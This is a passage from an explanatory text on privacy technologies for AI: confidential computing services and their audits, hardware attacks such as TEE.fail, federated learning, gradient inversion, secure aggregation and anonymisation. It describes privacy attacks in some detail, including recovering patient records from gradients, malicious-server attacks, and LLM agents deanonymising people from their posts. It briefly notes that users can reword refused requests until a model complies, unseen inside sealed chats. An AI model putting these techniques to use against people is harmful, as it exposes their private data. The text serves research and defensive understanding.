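Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, though they say Nvidia has reported similar results. Their measurements also leave out the time needed for attestation and for starting a virtual machine. Even so, homomorphic encryption slows a language model down far more, by a factor of thousands.

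### The main services

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, was the first such service for a mass market. It handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, describe Meta's system as essentially the same design. However, Apple built its servers around its own chips, while Meta buys from AMD and Nvidia, so faking an attestation at Meta would take a stolen key or a supplier's help. Apple's users have to trust one company as both operator and chipmaker, but Apple publishes the software its servers run for anyone to inspect, whereas Meta restricts access.

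Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 to summarise messages and help users write them. Questions to its AI assistant still reached Meta's servers in readable form until the company introduced Incognito Chat in May 2026. Incognito Chat handles only text and does not keep a conversation after the user leaves it. According to Christakis and Swire, Meta also plans Side Chat, which would give users private help with an existing WhatsApp conversation.

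In November 2025, Google followed Apple and Meta with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's AI chips. Google first used it for Pixel phone features such as summaries of recordings and suggestions based on a user's messages.

Smaller companies have built similar services on Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware. The browser company Brave added TEE-protected models to its assistant, Leo, in November 2025. At launch, Brave checked the attestations on its users' behalf, so they still had to trust Brave. Confer, a chatbot from Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike, lets users check the attestations themselves. Goodin (2026) reports in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* that all of Confer's software, including the language models, is open source and that users can verify which version is running.

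The Canadian company Cohere sells to businesses instead of consumers. In September 2026 it added confidential computing, at no extra charge, to Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate copy of its models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the system runs a new check for every request or only when it starts. A report that arrives with the answer is too late to keep a question away from the wrong machine. WhatsApp avoids this problem by checking the machine before sending it the question.

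### What auditors found in WhatsApp's system

The security company Trail of Bits examined Private Processing before its launch and published its findings in April 2026. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Several arose because the virtual machine used data that the measurement didn't cover.

One flaw involved a configuration file that the system loaded after measuring its software. A malicious employee at Meta could have added a setting to the file that made the machine load an extra program, which could have copied every message to another server. The attestation would still have looked valid because the measured software was unchanged. Meta now restricts the characters these settings can contain and blocks dangerous settings.

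The second flaw was in the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, and the measurement didn't include them. A malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device and given it permission to read the virtual machine's memory. The virtual machine would have granted this access itself, so encryption would not have prevented it. Meta's new start-up software verifies the tables, and any tampering now changes the measurement.

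A correct measurement can still miss an attack. Trail of Bits advises developers to measure everything a TEE loads or treat anything unmeasured as hostile.

The audit also led to the nonce in the exchange described above. In the earlier version, an attacker who broke into a TEE once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely, because the phone could not tell that the attestation was old.

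The full report by Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2026) describes two ways in which changing encryption keys could reveal who a user was, even when the content of their messages was hidden. For example, a server that gives one person a unique key can recognise that person whenever the key is used.

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly. It left the other eight, all minor or informational, unfixed and explained why. A second company, NCC Group, spent 115 working days auditing the message-summary service. According to Christakis and Swire, NCC Group confirmed from the source code that the service doesn't store messages, but warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay not colluding. Both audits predate Incognito Chat, so they may not cover all the code that now runs.

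These were mostly mistakes in how Meta used the hardware, and Meta could fix them with new software. Trail of Bits concludes that TEEs can support private AI features, but expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

### Attacks on the hardware

Flaws in the chips are harder to correct. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a small device placed between a server's memory and its socket. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) also works on DDR5, the type in current servers. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025).

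The attackers need physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Chuang and colleagues extracted secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's TEEs, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. With the stolen keys, they could make an AI model appear to be running under Nvidia's protection when it had none, without breaking Nvidia's GPU itself.

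The underlying weakness is that server chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext, so someone who watches the memory can recognise repeated values (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). An earlier Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but Intel dropped it, partly because it was slow. Fixing this in server chips would take new hardware, which Sakurai considers unrealistic for now.

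A stolen attestation key is more dangerous than stolen data from one server, because an attacker could use the key to pass off an unprotected machine as a sealed one. Guards at a cloud company's data centre would not prevent this, since the attacker could buy a server and extract its key at home. The attacker would still need a way to redirect people's requests to the fake machine.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remain outside what its technology is meant to withstand, and AMD gives the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The cryptographer Bruce Schneier disagrees, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these products are supposed to address. He has a point, since companies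 advertise TEEs as protection from the machine's owner, who always has physical access.

A partial remedy is to prove who owns a machine. In Sakurai's proposal, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The user's software checks that the identifier in the attestation is on one of those certificates. This check adds about five milliseconds. Intel has proposed a similar system for its own chips, and AMD offers cloud companies a special signing key. Meta now records the identities of its authorised machines in the public log. These measures can all expose an outsider's fake server, but they can't protect users from the organisation that issues the certificates.

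Physical security doesn't stop every attack on the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the root secret from Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips. The chip's attestation key is derived from this secret, so anyone who has the secret should be able to sign false reports that appear to come from that chip.

How much these attacks matter depends on who the attacker is. A TEE gives substantial protection to a hospital worried about a curious technician at a large cloud company, because the technician would have to tamper with a guarded server unnoticed. A journalist who fears that a government could force the company to cooperate has much less reason to rely on one.

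### The dispute over AI in encrypted messaging

TEEs are most controversial in messaging apps that use end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal. Only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt its messages, so the company delivering the messages can't read them. An AI feature that runs on a server has to decrypt the messages outside those devices.

In *AI Assistants*, de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues at New York University and Cornell argue that a TEE can't replace end-to-end encryption. End-to-end encryption relies on mathematics and correct software, while a TEE also relies on the design and manufacture of a chip, and researchers keep finding flaws in chips. The team recommends running AI on the user's own device whenever possible. If a server has to be involved, they believe nobody else should be able to read the messages without breaking the encryption, and a TEE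 doesn't meet this standard because an attacker can read them by breaking the hardware instead.

Civil-liberties groups have taken a similar position. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether TEEs on a company's servers solve the problem in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. They are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the device. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* more bluntly calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing "shaky", especially against an opponent as powerful as Meta.

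Supporters reply that critics are comparing TEEs with alternatives that can't yet handle large models. Phones can run only small ones, and homomorphic encryption, which would pass the researchers' test, is far too slow. Christakis and Swire accept that a TEE is weaker than end-to-end encryption, but call it the closest equivalent available for a service that has to process data on a server. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* adds that the remaining risks involve sophisticated attacks, whereas an ordinary chatbot's records can be exposed by a subpoena or an employee with a database password.

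De Alfaro and colleagues also consider TEEs a significant improvement over processing readable messages, but the two sides disagree about what the alternative is. The woman with the blood test might otherwise have typed her question into an ordinary chatbot, so Incognito Chat is a clear gain for her. But if a member of a family group asks for a summary of the chat, messages that would have stayed on the family's phones go to Meta's servers. Even a well-built TEE adds a place where those messages could leak, and the other members may not have agreed to send them there.

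Many of the critics' demands therefore concern consent. Knodel and Fábrega (2025), in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, want AI features in encrypted apps to be off by default, with a separate choice for each feature and attention to the consent of whole groups. They also want companies to say openly when a feature offers weaker protection than end-to-end encryption. Meta's system meets some of these demands, since its AI features are optional and a WhatsApp setting lets people prevent their messages from being used for AI.

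Running everything on the phone doesn't remove the problem either, because an AI agent with access to the phone can read messages after the app has decrypted them. In November 2026, Signal began limiting such access by default. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, Klosowski (2026) welcomes the change as a useful barrier.

### What a provider can no longer see

A company that can't read conversations can't use them for advertising or training, and can't review them for misuse. Companies that run ordinary chatbots scan conversations automatically and pass some to human reviewers, for example when a user seems to be planning violence. In Incognito Chat, the model can refuse a dangerous request, but a person sees the conversation only if the user reports it.

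Marlinspike regards this as an advantage. He thinks AI companies should monitor their models for bad tendencies instead of monitoring their users, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* argues on more practical grounds that if a program inside the TEE could send suspicious conversations to reviewers, Meta could read those conversations, and users couldn't predict which ones the program would select. It might select a conversation in which someone asks about an overdose out of worry.

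The drawback is that nobody outside the TEE notices when a user keeps rewording a refused request until the model complies. Checking the model in advance, as Marlinspike suggests, can make these attempts less likely to succeed but can't identify who is making them. Providers that adopt sealed chats therefore depend more on their models refusing reliably.

### Training inside a TEE

A hospital can also use a TEE to train a model in the cloud without showing its records to the cloud company. Two hospitals that can't exchange records could both send them to the same TEE, once each has checked the code. This would be much faster than secure multi-party computation, but an attacker who broke into the TEE could read both hospitals' records. Breaking into a single server under multi-party computation would reveal only random-looking shares.

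Like multi-party computation, a TEE doesn't limit what the finished model reveals. This is one reason de Alfaro and colleagues oppose training shared models on encrypted messages, even with protected hardware.

But a TEE can make differential privacy easier to trust. Normally, patients have to trust that the trainer added the right amount of noise. If the training program adds the noise inside a TEE, anyone who has examined the code can use the attestation to confirm that this program handled the records. Some federated learning systems use the same approach to combine updates from people's phones.

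## Keeping raw data on the device: federated learning and secure aggregation

Federated learning leaves records where they are and sends the model to them, whereas a trusted execution environment protects records after people have sent them to a server. Google introduced the method in 2016. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Google has used it for next-word prediction, emoji suggestions and suggested replies on Android phones, and Apple has used it for Siri and its QuickType keyboard. Organisations can also take part, and hospitals have trained joint models on their medical records this way, while banks have trained fraud detectors.

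### One round of federated averaging

The standard method, federated averaging, works in rounds.

1. The server chooses some of the available participants and sends them the model's current parameters. A phone usually counts as available only when it is charging and on Wi-Fi.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data for several steps.
3. It returns an update, which is the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received.
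4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to participants with more data, and adds the result to its model.

In symbols, if participant k has nₖ of the n records and returns the update Δₖ,

new parameters = old parameters + Σ (nₖ/n) × Δₖ

Suppose one parameter is 1.50, and three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patients return updates of +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1. The weighted average is 0.04 + 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.04, so the parameter becomes 1.54.

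In a simpler version called FedSGD, each participant calculates and sends a single gradient. Taking several steps between messages reduces communication, but it causes problems when the hospitals' patients differ a lot, because each copy of the model drifts towards its own patients. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, point out that such differences also make malicious updates harder to spot, because honest updates already vary widely.

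A related method, split learning, divides the model between the device and the server. The device runs the first few layers and sends their outputs to the server, which runs the rest and sends gradients back.

In either method, the server receives no records, only numbers that the participants have calculated from them.

### Reading a record off a gradient

Recovering training data from those numbers is called gradient inversion. The simplest case is a network whose first layer is linear. Each neuron in the layer multiplies the inputs x by its weights w and adds a number b, called the bias, to get z = w·x + b. Let d be the rate at which the model's error changes with z. The gradient for the weights is then d·x, and the gradient for the bias is d. The server receives both, so it can divide one by the other:

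x = (gradient for the weights) ÷ (gradient for the bias)

If a patient is 61 with a blood pressure of 140, and d is 0.5, the hospital sends 30.5 and 70 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight values by the bias value gives 61 and 140, the patient's exact record.

With more than one patient, the division gives a weighted average of their records. If the hospital adds a second patient, aged 35 with a blood pressure of 120 and a d of 0.3, the gradients total 41 and 106 for the weights and 0.8 for the bias. The server gets an age of 51.25 and a blood pressure of 132.5, which match neither patient. But many networks apply ReLU after the first layer, so a patient whose z is negative at a neuron adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one patient in the batch activates a certain neuron, the server can still recover that patient's record from the neuron's gradient.

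For other kinds of network, the attacking server works by trial and error. It starts with a random image, calculates the gradient that image would produce, and keeps adjusting the image until its gradient resembles the real one. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that this basic method has hardly changed since the first such attack in 2019.

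### How well the attacks work now

*Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) and *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), both from the same French group, review earlier attacks and add much stronger ones.

| Published | Server | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | honest-but-curious | noisy images, from batches of up to about 50 |
| 2023 | honest-but-curious | about 70% of a batch of 128 table rows |
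| 2024 | honest-but-curious | exact data, from batches of up to about 25 |
| 2025 | honest-but-curious | exact data, from batches of up to 200 |
| 2025 | malicious | virtually all of 4,096 sensor records, in 50 rounds |
| 2026 | malicious | all of 2,048 census-survey records, in 11 rounds |

The exact attacks by honest-but-curious servers work only if the batch is smaller than the number of values in each record. An image has thousands of values, but a hospital's table may have only 20 columns, so the attacks would not work on a batch of 100 patients.

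Images have proved harder to recover than early results suggested. Valadi and colleagues attacked modern image classifiers under conditions that favoured the attacker, with a single image per update and its label already known. They recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of the five standard models, Swin-T, and traces of colour or noise from the others. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when the clients trained them in the usual way. Small design choices mattered a great deal. One version of ResNet18 was vulnerable, but another of the same size, with its operations in a different order, was not.

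Most of that team works for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, but their negative results are credible because they first showed that their attack beat earlier ones on a vulnerable network. They excluded attackers who already know roughly what the images look like and servers that tamper with the model. They also leave open whether the findings apply to other kinds of data. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that expose text through the gradients of language models, and others that exploit leaks that build up over several rounds.

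A server that alters the model can do far more. For example, it can set the weights and biases of two neurons so that one activates only for patients over 60 and the other only for patients over 62. It sets the later layers so that any patient who activates both neurons contributes equally to their gradients. The two gradients then differ only by the contribution of patients aged 61 or 62. If there is one such patient, the server subtracts one neuron's gradients from the other's, then divides the weight difference by the bias difference to recover the whole record. If there are several, it adds thresholds between the two in the next round. Real attacks use a random combination of all the facts in the record instead of age, and test up to a thousand thresholds at once.

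With this method, Diana and colleagues recovered, within 10 rounds, every image in every batch they tried. On records of 561 phone-sensor measurements each, they recovered nearly all of a batch of 4,096 in 50 rounds, while an earlier attack recovered about 2%.

In the 2025 attack, the server couldn't always distinguish a real record from a blend of two. After four rounds on the census-survey data, it had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones. The 2026 version randomly changes the last layer in every round, so a single record comes back as the same values on a different scale, while a blend changes its proportions. Diana and colleagues used this difference to identify the real records and recover the income that the model was meant to predict, with no false records in that experiment.

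Both attacks need a fairly simple network, the same client over many rounds, and a client that accepts whatever model it receives. In the main experiments, the client also computes a single gradient over all its data. These conditions are more plausible with a few hospitals than with millions of phones.

Clients could inspect the model before using it. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, study how to detect servers that change a model's structure or parameters to make it leak. *MAUI* (2025) describes an attack that makes subtler changes, designed to evade such detection even when clients train and share only the model's final classification layer. Participants can also be attackers. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025), a participant manipulates its own updates to reconstruct other participants' data, and some standard defences make the leak worse.

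### Adding up updates without seeing them

The server needs only the average of the updates, so secure aggregation hides each individual update with random masks that cancel out in the sum.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have updates of 4, 7 and 1. Each pair of phones shares a secret mask, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The masks are 10 for Anna and Ben, −3 for Anna and Carla, and 5 for Ben and Carla.

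| Phone | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | + 10 + (−3) | 11 |
| Ben | 7 | − 10 + 5 | 2 |
| Carla | 1 | − (−3) − 5 | −1 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server adds 11, 2 and −1 to get 12, the true sum. In practice, the phones calculate modulo a large number and draw the masks from its whole range, so each masked value looks completely random.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues made this workable for phones in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). A real update may contain millions of numbers, and exchanging a mask of that length with every other phone would take too much data. Each pair of phones therefore agrees on a short secret seed and expands it into a full-length mask. To agree on the seed, the two phones use Diffie–Hellman key agreement, in which they exchange public values through the server and each calculates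 the same secret, which the server cannot calculate. With 1,024 phones and about a million numbers per update, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

### When a phone drops out

Phones often lose their connection partway through. If Carla's phone drops out before sending its value, the server gets 13 instead of 11, the sum of Anna's and Ben's updates. The extra 2 comes from the masks they share with Carla, −3 and 5.

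To prepare for this, each phone starts by splitting its secret key into shares and sending them to the others. It takes a minimum number of phones, called the threshold, to reconstruct the key, and any smaller group learns nothing about it. When Carla drops out, the remaining phones send their shares of her key to the server, which recalculates her masks and removes the extra 2.

The server can work out that Carla's update was 1 if her phone was only slow and its −1 arrives after the server has learned her masks. A dishonest server could also pretend that she had dropped out to get her masks.

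Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with a second mask that each phone chooses for itself and also splits into shares. If Carla's is 20, she sends 19 instead of −1. If a phone drops out, the others reveal their shares of its key. Otherwise, they reveal their shares of its second mask. They never reveal both for the same phone. If the server has Carla's pairwise masks and then receives her late message, it gets 21, which still hides the 1. The version for malicious servers has the phones sign the list of who is still taking part, so that the server can't send different lists to different phones. It also needs a trusted register of phones, or the server could invent participants.

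### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation can make membership inference attacks much less effective. In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), several medical institutions jointly analyse immune cells from donors. An attack on each institution's own results had an AUC of 0.906, where 0.5 is guessing, but the AUC fell to 0.609 when the attacker saw only the combined result. Small institutions gain the most, since the AUC without secure aggregation was 0.98 with 20 donors per institution, compared with 0.61 with 130.

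A sum still isn't anonymous. If Anna and Ben reveal their updates to the server, it can subtract 4 and 7 from 12 to get Carla's 1. A sum can also show that someone in the group typed a rare word, though not who. *ACCESS-FL* (2024) summarises research which found that with FedSGD, the possible leak shrinks in proportion to the number of participants but grows with the number of rounds.

A malicious server can sometimes bypass secure aggregation by sending different models to different people, as Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021). If it sends everyone except Carla a model whose neurons never activate, their gradients are all zero, and the "sum" is Carla's update alone, however many people take part. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that existing systems gave a "false sense of security". One remedy is to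 make the masks depend on the model each phone received, so that they cancel only if all the models are identical.

A server can still send every client the same malicious model. To the server, a secure sum looks like the gradient of one very large batch, and the 2025 attack by Diana and colleagues was designed to extract individual records from such batches. They expect that with enough rounds it could recover the records behind a secure sum, though not whose they were. The only robust defence they know of is for clients to add noise to their own updates.

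Some researchers do not consider the noise added for differential privacy necessary. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) accepts that secure aggregation protects less than differential privacy, but notes that it does not reduce accuracy and that participants can detect or prevent the known active attacks. *FPLIER* (2026), a federated system for analysing biological pathways, relies on secure aggregation and uses tests to find settings that seem safe, though such tests cover only known attacks.

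### Noise from many devices

In distributed differential privacy, each phone adds a small part of the noise before masking its update. Unlike in central differential privacy, the server never sees the exact sum, and the noisy sum is much more accurate than it would be with local differential privacy.

Independent noise partly cancels out, so the total grows only with the square root of the number of phones:

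noise per phone = total noise ÷ √(number of phones)

If the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 100 and 10,000 phones take part, each phone adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. That much noise would hardly protect an update on its own, but the masks hide individual updates, so the server sees only the noisy sum. Phones must also clip their updates, as in DP-SGD, and the noise must be whole numbers because the masks work modulo a whole number. If many phones drop out or secretly leave out their noise, the guarantee weakens, so engineers may add extra noise.

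| Arrangement | What the server can read | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning alone | every update | the server not to analyse updates or alter the model |
| With noise added by the server | every update | the server to add the noise and delete the updates |
| With secure aggregation | the exact sum | the server not to alter the model or collude with too many phones |
| With secure aggregation and distributed noise | the noisy sum | enough phones to add their noise |
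| With a TEE | the program's output | the chip, and whoever checks the program |

In all five cases, people also have to trust the software on their own phones, which usually comes from the company that runs the server.

### Google's keyboard

Gboard is the best-documented large deployment. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, February 2024) reported that Google trained all of Gboard's neural next-word models with federated learning and differential privacy, covering more than 30 models in at least seven languages and 15 countries. Their ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee covers everything a user contributes, which makes it much stronger than one that covers a single message.

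Large populations make a small ε possible. Most models used at least 6,500 phones per round. The Brazilian Portuguese model reached an ε of 0.994 with more than 12,000 phones per round, each taking part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Spain has fewer users, and the ε of its Spanish model was 8.9 in 2022, then fell to 5.37 and later to 3.42. The last drop came from a better way of generating noise. Google can't choose phones at random because it depends on which ones are charging, so it can't use privacy accounting that relies on random batches. It uses a method called DP-FTRL instead, in which the noise in one round partly cancels noise from earlier rounds.

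These figures describe what someone with the finished model could learn. The server added the noise, and only two models, Spanish in Spain and English in the United States, also used secure aggregation. The others had much weaker technical protection against Google itself than their ε values indicate. Google also pretrained the models on public web text, which ε doesn't cover.

### From phones to sealed servers

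Google has since changed its system, as *Toward provably private learning from federated data* describes. Phones now encrypt their training data and upload it instead of calculating gradients. Meta has used an intermediate design, in which phones still calculate their updates but a TEE combines them.

Before uploading, the phone checks a public log for the list of programs that may process its data. A key service, which itself runs in TEEs, gives the decryption key only to those programs. They train the model inside TEEs, add the noise and release only the protected result. The keys expire after a set time, for example 30 days, after which nobody should be able to decrypt the data. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how Google used the approach earlier to find new words for the keyboard, and how outsiders can inspect all the server software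 that affects privacy.

For a Japanese model, the old system trained for 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. With all the data in one place, the program can also space out each phone's contributions evenly. For an English model, no phone took part more than three times in 5,000 rounds, compared with up to eight before, so the same privacy budget required about half as much noise.

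Google then tested an English model on 3.5 million phones. People typed as fast with it as with the existing model and corrected its suggestions about as often, although it used a third of the existing model's privacy budget and took three weeks to train instead of two months. Google states the budgets in a different unit, but at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ they correspond to an ε of roughly 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the existing one.

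In return, users depend on the hardware. An attacker who defeats the new TEEs could read what people typed, whereas one who broke into the old server would have found updates. Attacks such as TEE.fail make this a practical concern. But users of the old system could not check what the server did with their updates. The new system seems to protect users better against a company that quietly changes its own code, but worse against an attacker who can break the chips. So far, Google has used it only for small models of up to 10 million parameters.

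Google still calls this federated learning. In 2024 its engineers redefined the term to require that participants control who may use their data and how, rather than that the data stay on the device. Users can therefore no longer tell from the name alone where their data are.

### What keeping data local is good for

In its original form, federated learning reduces central collection. Staab and colleagues class it as minimisation before data leave the person. A keyboard company that trains this way has no archive of its users' messages for a thief to copy, a court to demand or a new manager to use for advertising, and it can delete each update after use. Secure aggregation and noise can't replace this benefit, because they do nothing about an archive that already exists.

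The benefit is smaller for hospitals. Each already holds its patients' records, so federated learning only avoids the extra copy that a shared database would need. It doesn't keep those records private from the hospital itself, and a secure sum over three or four participants hides much less than one over 6,500 phones.

Companies often go further and say that data are private because they never leave the device. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The country's data protection authority concluded that the model weights they exchanged might contain sensitive information, which the other provider could possibly reconstruct. The project was promising, but the providers didn't extend it. Valadi and colleagues warn against abandoning useful projects too early,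 and the authority has since become more favourable to the technique where organisations assess the risks properly. But its caution was reasonable, because the pilot used tables of patient data, and the newest attacks can recover such records exactly if the server alters the model.

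## Changing the data before sharing them: anonymisation and synthetic data

Federated learning requires its participants to stay involved throughout training. A much older approach is for the hospital to alter a copy of its records until the copy seems harmless, then hand it over. The recipient can train any model on the copy with ordinary software at normal speed, and the hospital has nothing more to do. But the hospital loses control of the copy, so the patients' protection depends mainly on how well it altered the records.

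### Replacing names with codes

A direct identifier, such as a name, phone number or home address, identifies one person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as an age, postcode or date of admission, identifies one person only in combination with others.

Pseudonymisation replaces direct identifiers with codes. The hospital might replace Maria Keller's name with P-4071 and keep the list that matches codes to names in a separate system. Researchers can still link her March blood test to her June diagnosis, and the hospital can contact her if they find something urgent. The Alan Turing Institute's *Privacy and Anonymisation* contrasts this with anonymisation, after which nobody should be able to identify her, even with additional information.

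The codes have to be random or depend on a secret key. A plain hash of a ten-digit patient number offers little protection, because anyone can hash all ten billion possible numbers in about an hour and look up the matches. Even a perfect code leaves the quasi-identifiers unchanged.

### Making patients look alike

A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. The hospital can achieve this by generalising values, for example by replacing an exact age with an age band, or by suppressing them, which means leaving them out.

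| Age | Postcode | Released age | Released postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 4051 | 30–39 | 405* | HIV |
| 35 | 4053 | 30–39 | 405* | HIV |
| 38 | 4058 | 30–39 | 405* | HIV |
| 52 | 4102 | 50–59 | 410* | asthma |
| 55 | 4104 | 50–59 | 410* | diabetes |
| 59 | 4106 | 50–59 | 410* | depression |

Suppose a woman knows that her neighbour is 35, lives in postcode 4053 and was a patient at this hospital. She would find his record at once if the exact values had been released. In the released columns, three records match what she knows, so k is 3 and she can't tell which one is his. But all three patients have HIV, so she still learns his diagnosis.

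ℓ-diversity closes this gap by requiring at least ℓ different diagnoses in every group. The patients in their fifties have three, but those in their thirties have only one. The hospital could merge the groups into a single one, aged 30–59 with postcode 4***. The neighbour would then be one of six patients with four different diagnoses, though the woman could still guess HIV with a 50% chance of being right. Different diagnoses can also amount to much the same thing. If a group contains gastritis, a stomach ulcer and stomach cancer, she learns that he has something wrong with his stomach.

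t-closeness therefore compares the diagnoses in each group with those in the whole table. For categories like these, the usual measure is

distance = ½ × Σ |share in the group − share in the whole table|

and no group may exceed a limit t. HIV makes up 50% of the table and each other diagnosis about 17%. Among the patients in their thirties HIV makes up 100%, so the distance is ½ × (50% + 17% + 17% + 17%), or about 0.5. It is also 0.5 for the patients in their fifties. Merging everyone brings the distance down to zero, but the table then contains nothing about how diagnosis varies with age or place, which is what a disease model would need to learn.

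All three definitions depend on the hospital guessing correctly which columns an attacker can look up. They can also fail when two organisations release data about the same person. If the neighbour's group at one hospital has HIV, asthma and diabetes, and his group at another has HIV, gout and depression, the only diagnosis in both is HIV.

### From voter lists to language models

In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in hospital records without names by matching them with a voter list that gave people's date of birth, sex and postcode. She later calculated that these three facts together single out 87% of Americans, although a subsequent estimate by Philippe Golle was 63%.

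In 2006 Netflix published the film ratings of about half a million subscribers, without names, for a programming contest. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a few ratings with approximate dates were usually enough to find someone's record, and they matched some subscribers to public reviews on the film site IMDb. k-anonymity is of little use for such data because any film can serve as a quasi-identifier, and with thousands of films almost no two subscribers have similar records.

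That attack required specialists and a purpose-built algorithm. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the same task with only general instructions. The agents had to find a person among 1,000 Netflix subscribers from a few ratings, with dates up to three weeks off and scores often off by one star. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the original method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time.

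The larger change is that attackers can now identify people from ordinary writing. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues describe a four-step attack in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). A language model summarises what a person's posts reveal about their work, location and interests. A search program compares the summary with thousands of others and picks the most similar. A stronger model then chooses one of these candidates or none. Finally, it rates its confidence in the match so that the attacker can discard weak ones.

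The researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links. With the threshold set so that 99% of matches were correct, the attack found 45.1% of the people. An adapted version of the Netflix attack found 0.1%. In a separate test, an agent with web access named 67% of 338 Hacker News users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

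These people had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than someone who wants to stay hidden. Matching people's posts across different film communities on Reddit was much harder, and the attack found only 2.8% of them at the same 99% threshold. It found more of the people who had written more. At a looser threshold of 90%, it found 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

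In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about AI at work, with identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, and Lermen and colleagues believe they identified nine of 33. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 and found 43 matches that passed their checks, or 3.4%. The risk seems to fall mainly on people who describe something distinctive, such as a research project.

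### Redacting text and prompts

Redaction software looks for personal details such as names, places and phone numbers and replaces them with placeholders. Companies increasingly use it on prompts for language models. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a set-up in which a program changes a customer's name to something like PERSON_1 before the prompt leaves the company, and can put the name back into the answer. The model's provider, and anyone who later reads the provider's logs, sees the placeholder instead of the name but can still read the rest of the text.

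Wen and Li tested how much this helps prevent identification. They had a language model write 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, then removed direct identifiers. The best AI agents identified the people behind 47–48% of the interviews. Wen and Li tested the defences on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one agent had already identified, so the starting figure in the table is high.

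| Change to the interview | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Standard software masks names, places and similar | 62.0% |
| The same, then a paraphrase | 45.9% |
| A specially trained model removes revealing passages | 35.1% |
| False details replace true ones | 34.2% |

After the standard masking, at least one of the 12 attackers could still identify 85.3% of the people. A job description, a project and a time span can together identify someone without a name. Adding false details was the most effective defence, but some models noticed the contradictions and attributed them to transcription errors. The false details would also mislead honest researchers. Blocking web search would not be enough either, because three freely downloadable models identified 15–28% of the 822 people from what they had learned in training. People with little information about them online should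 be harder to identify than the people in this study.

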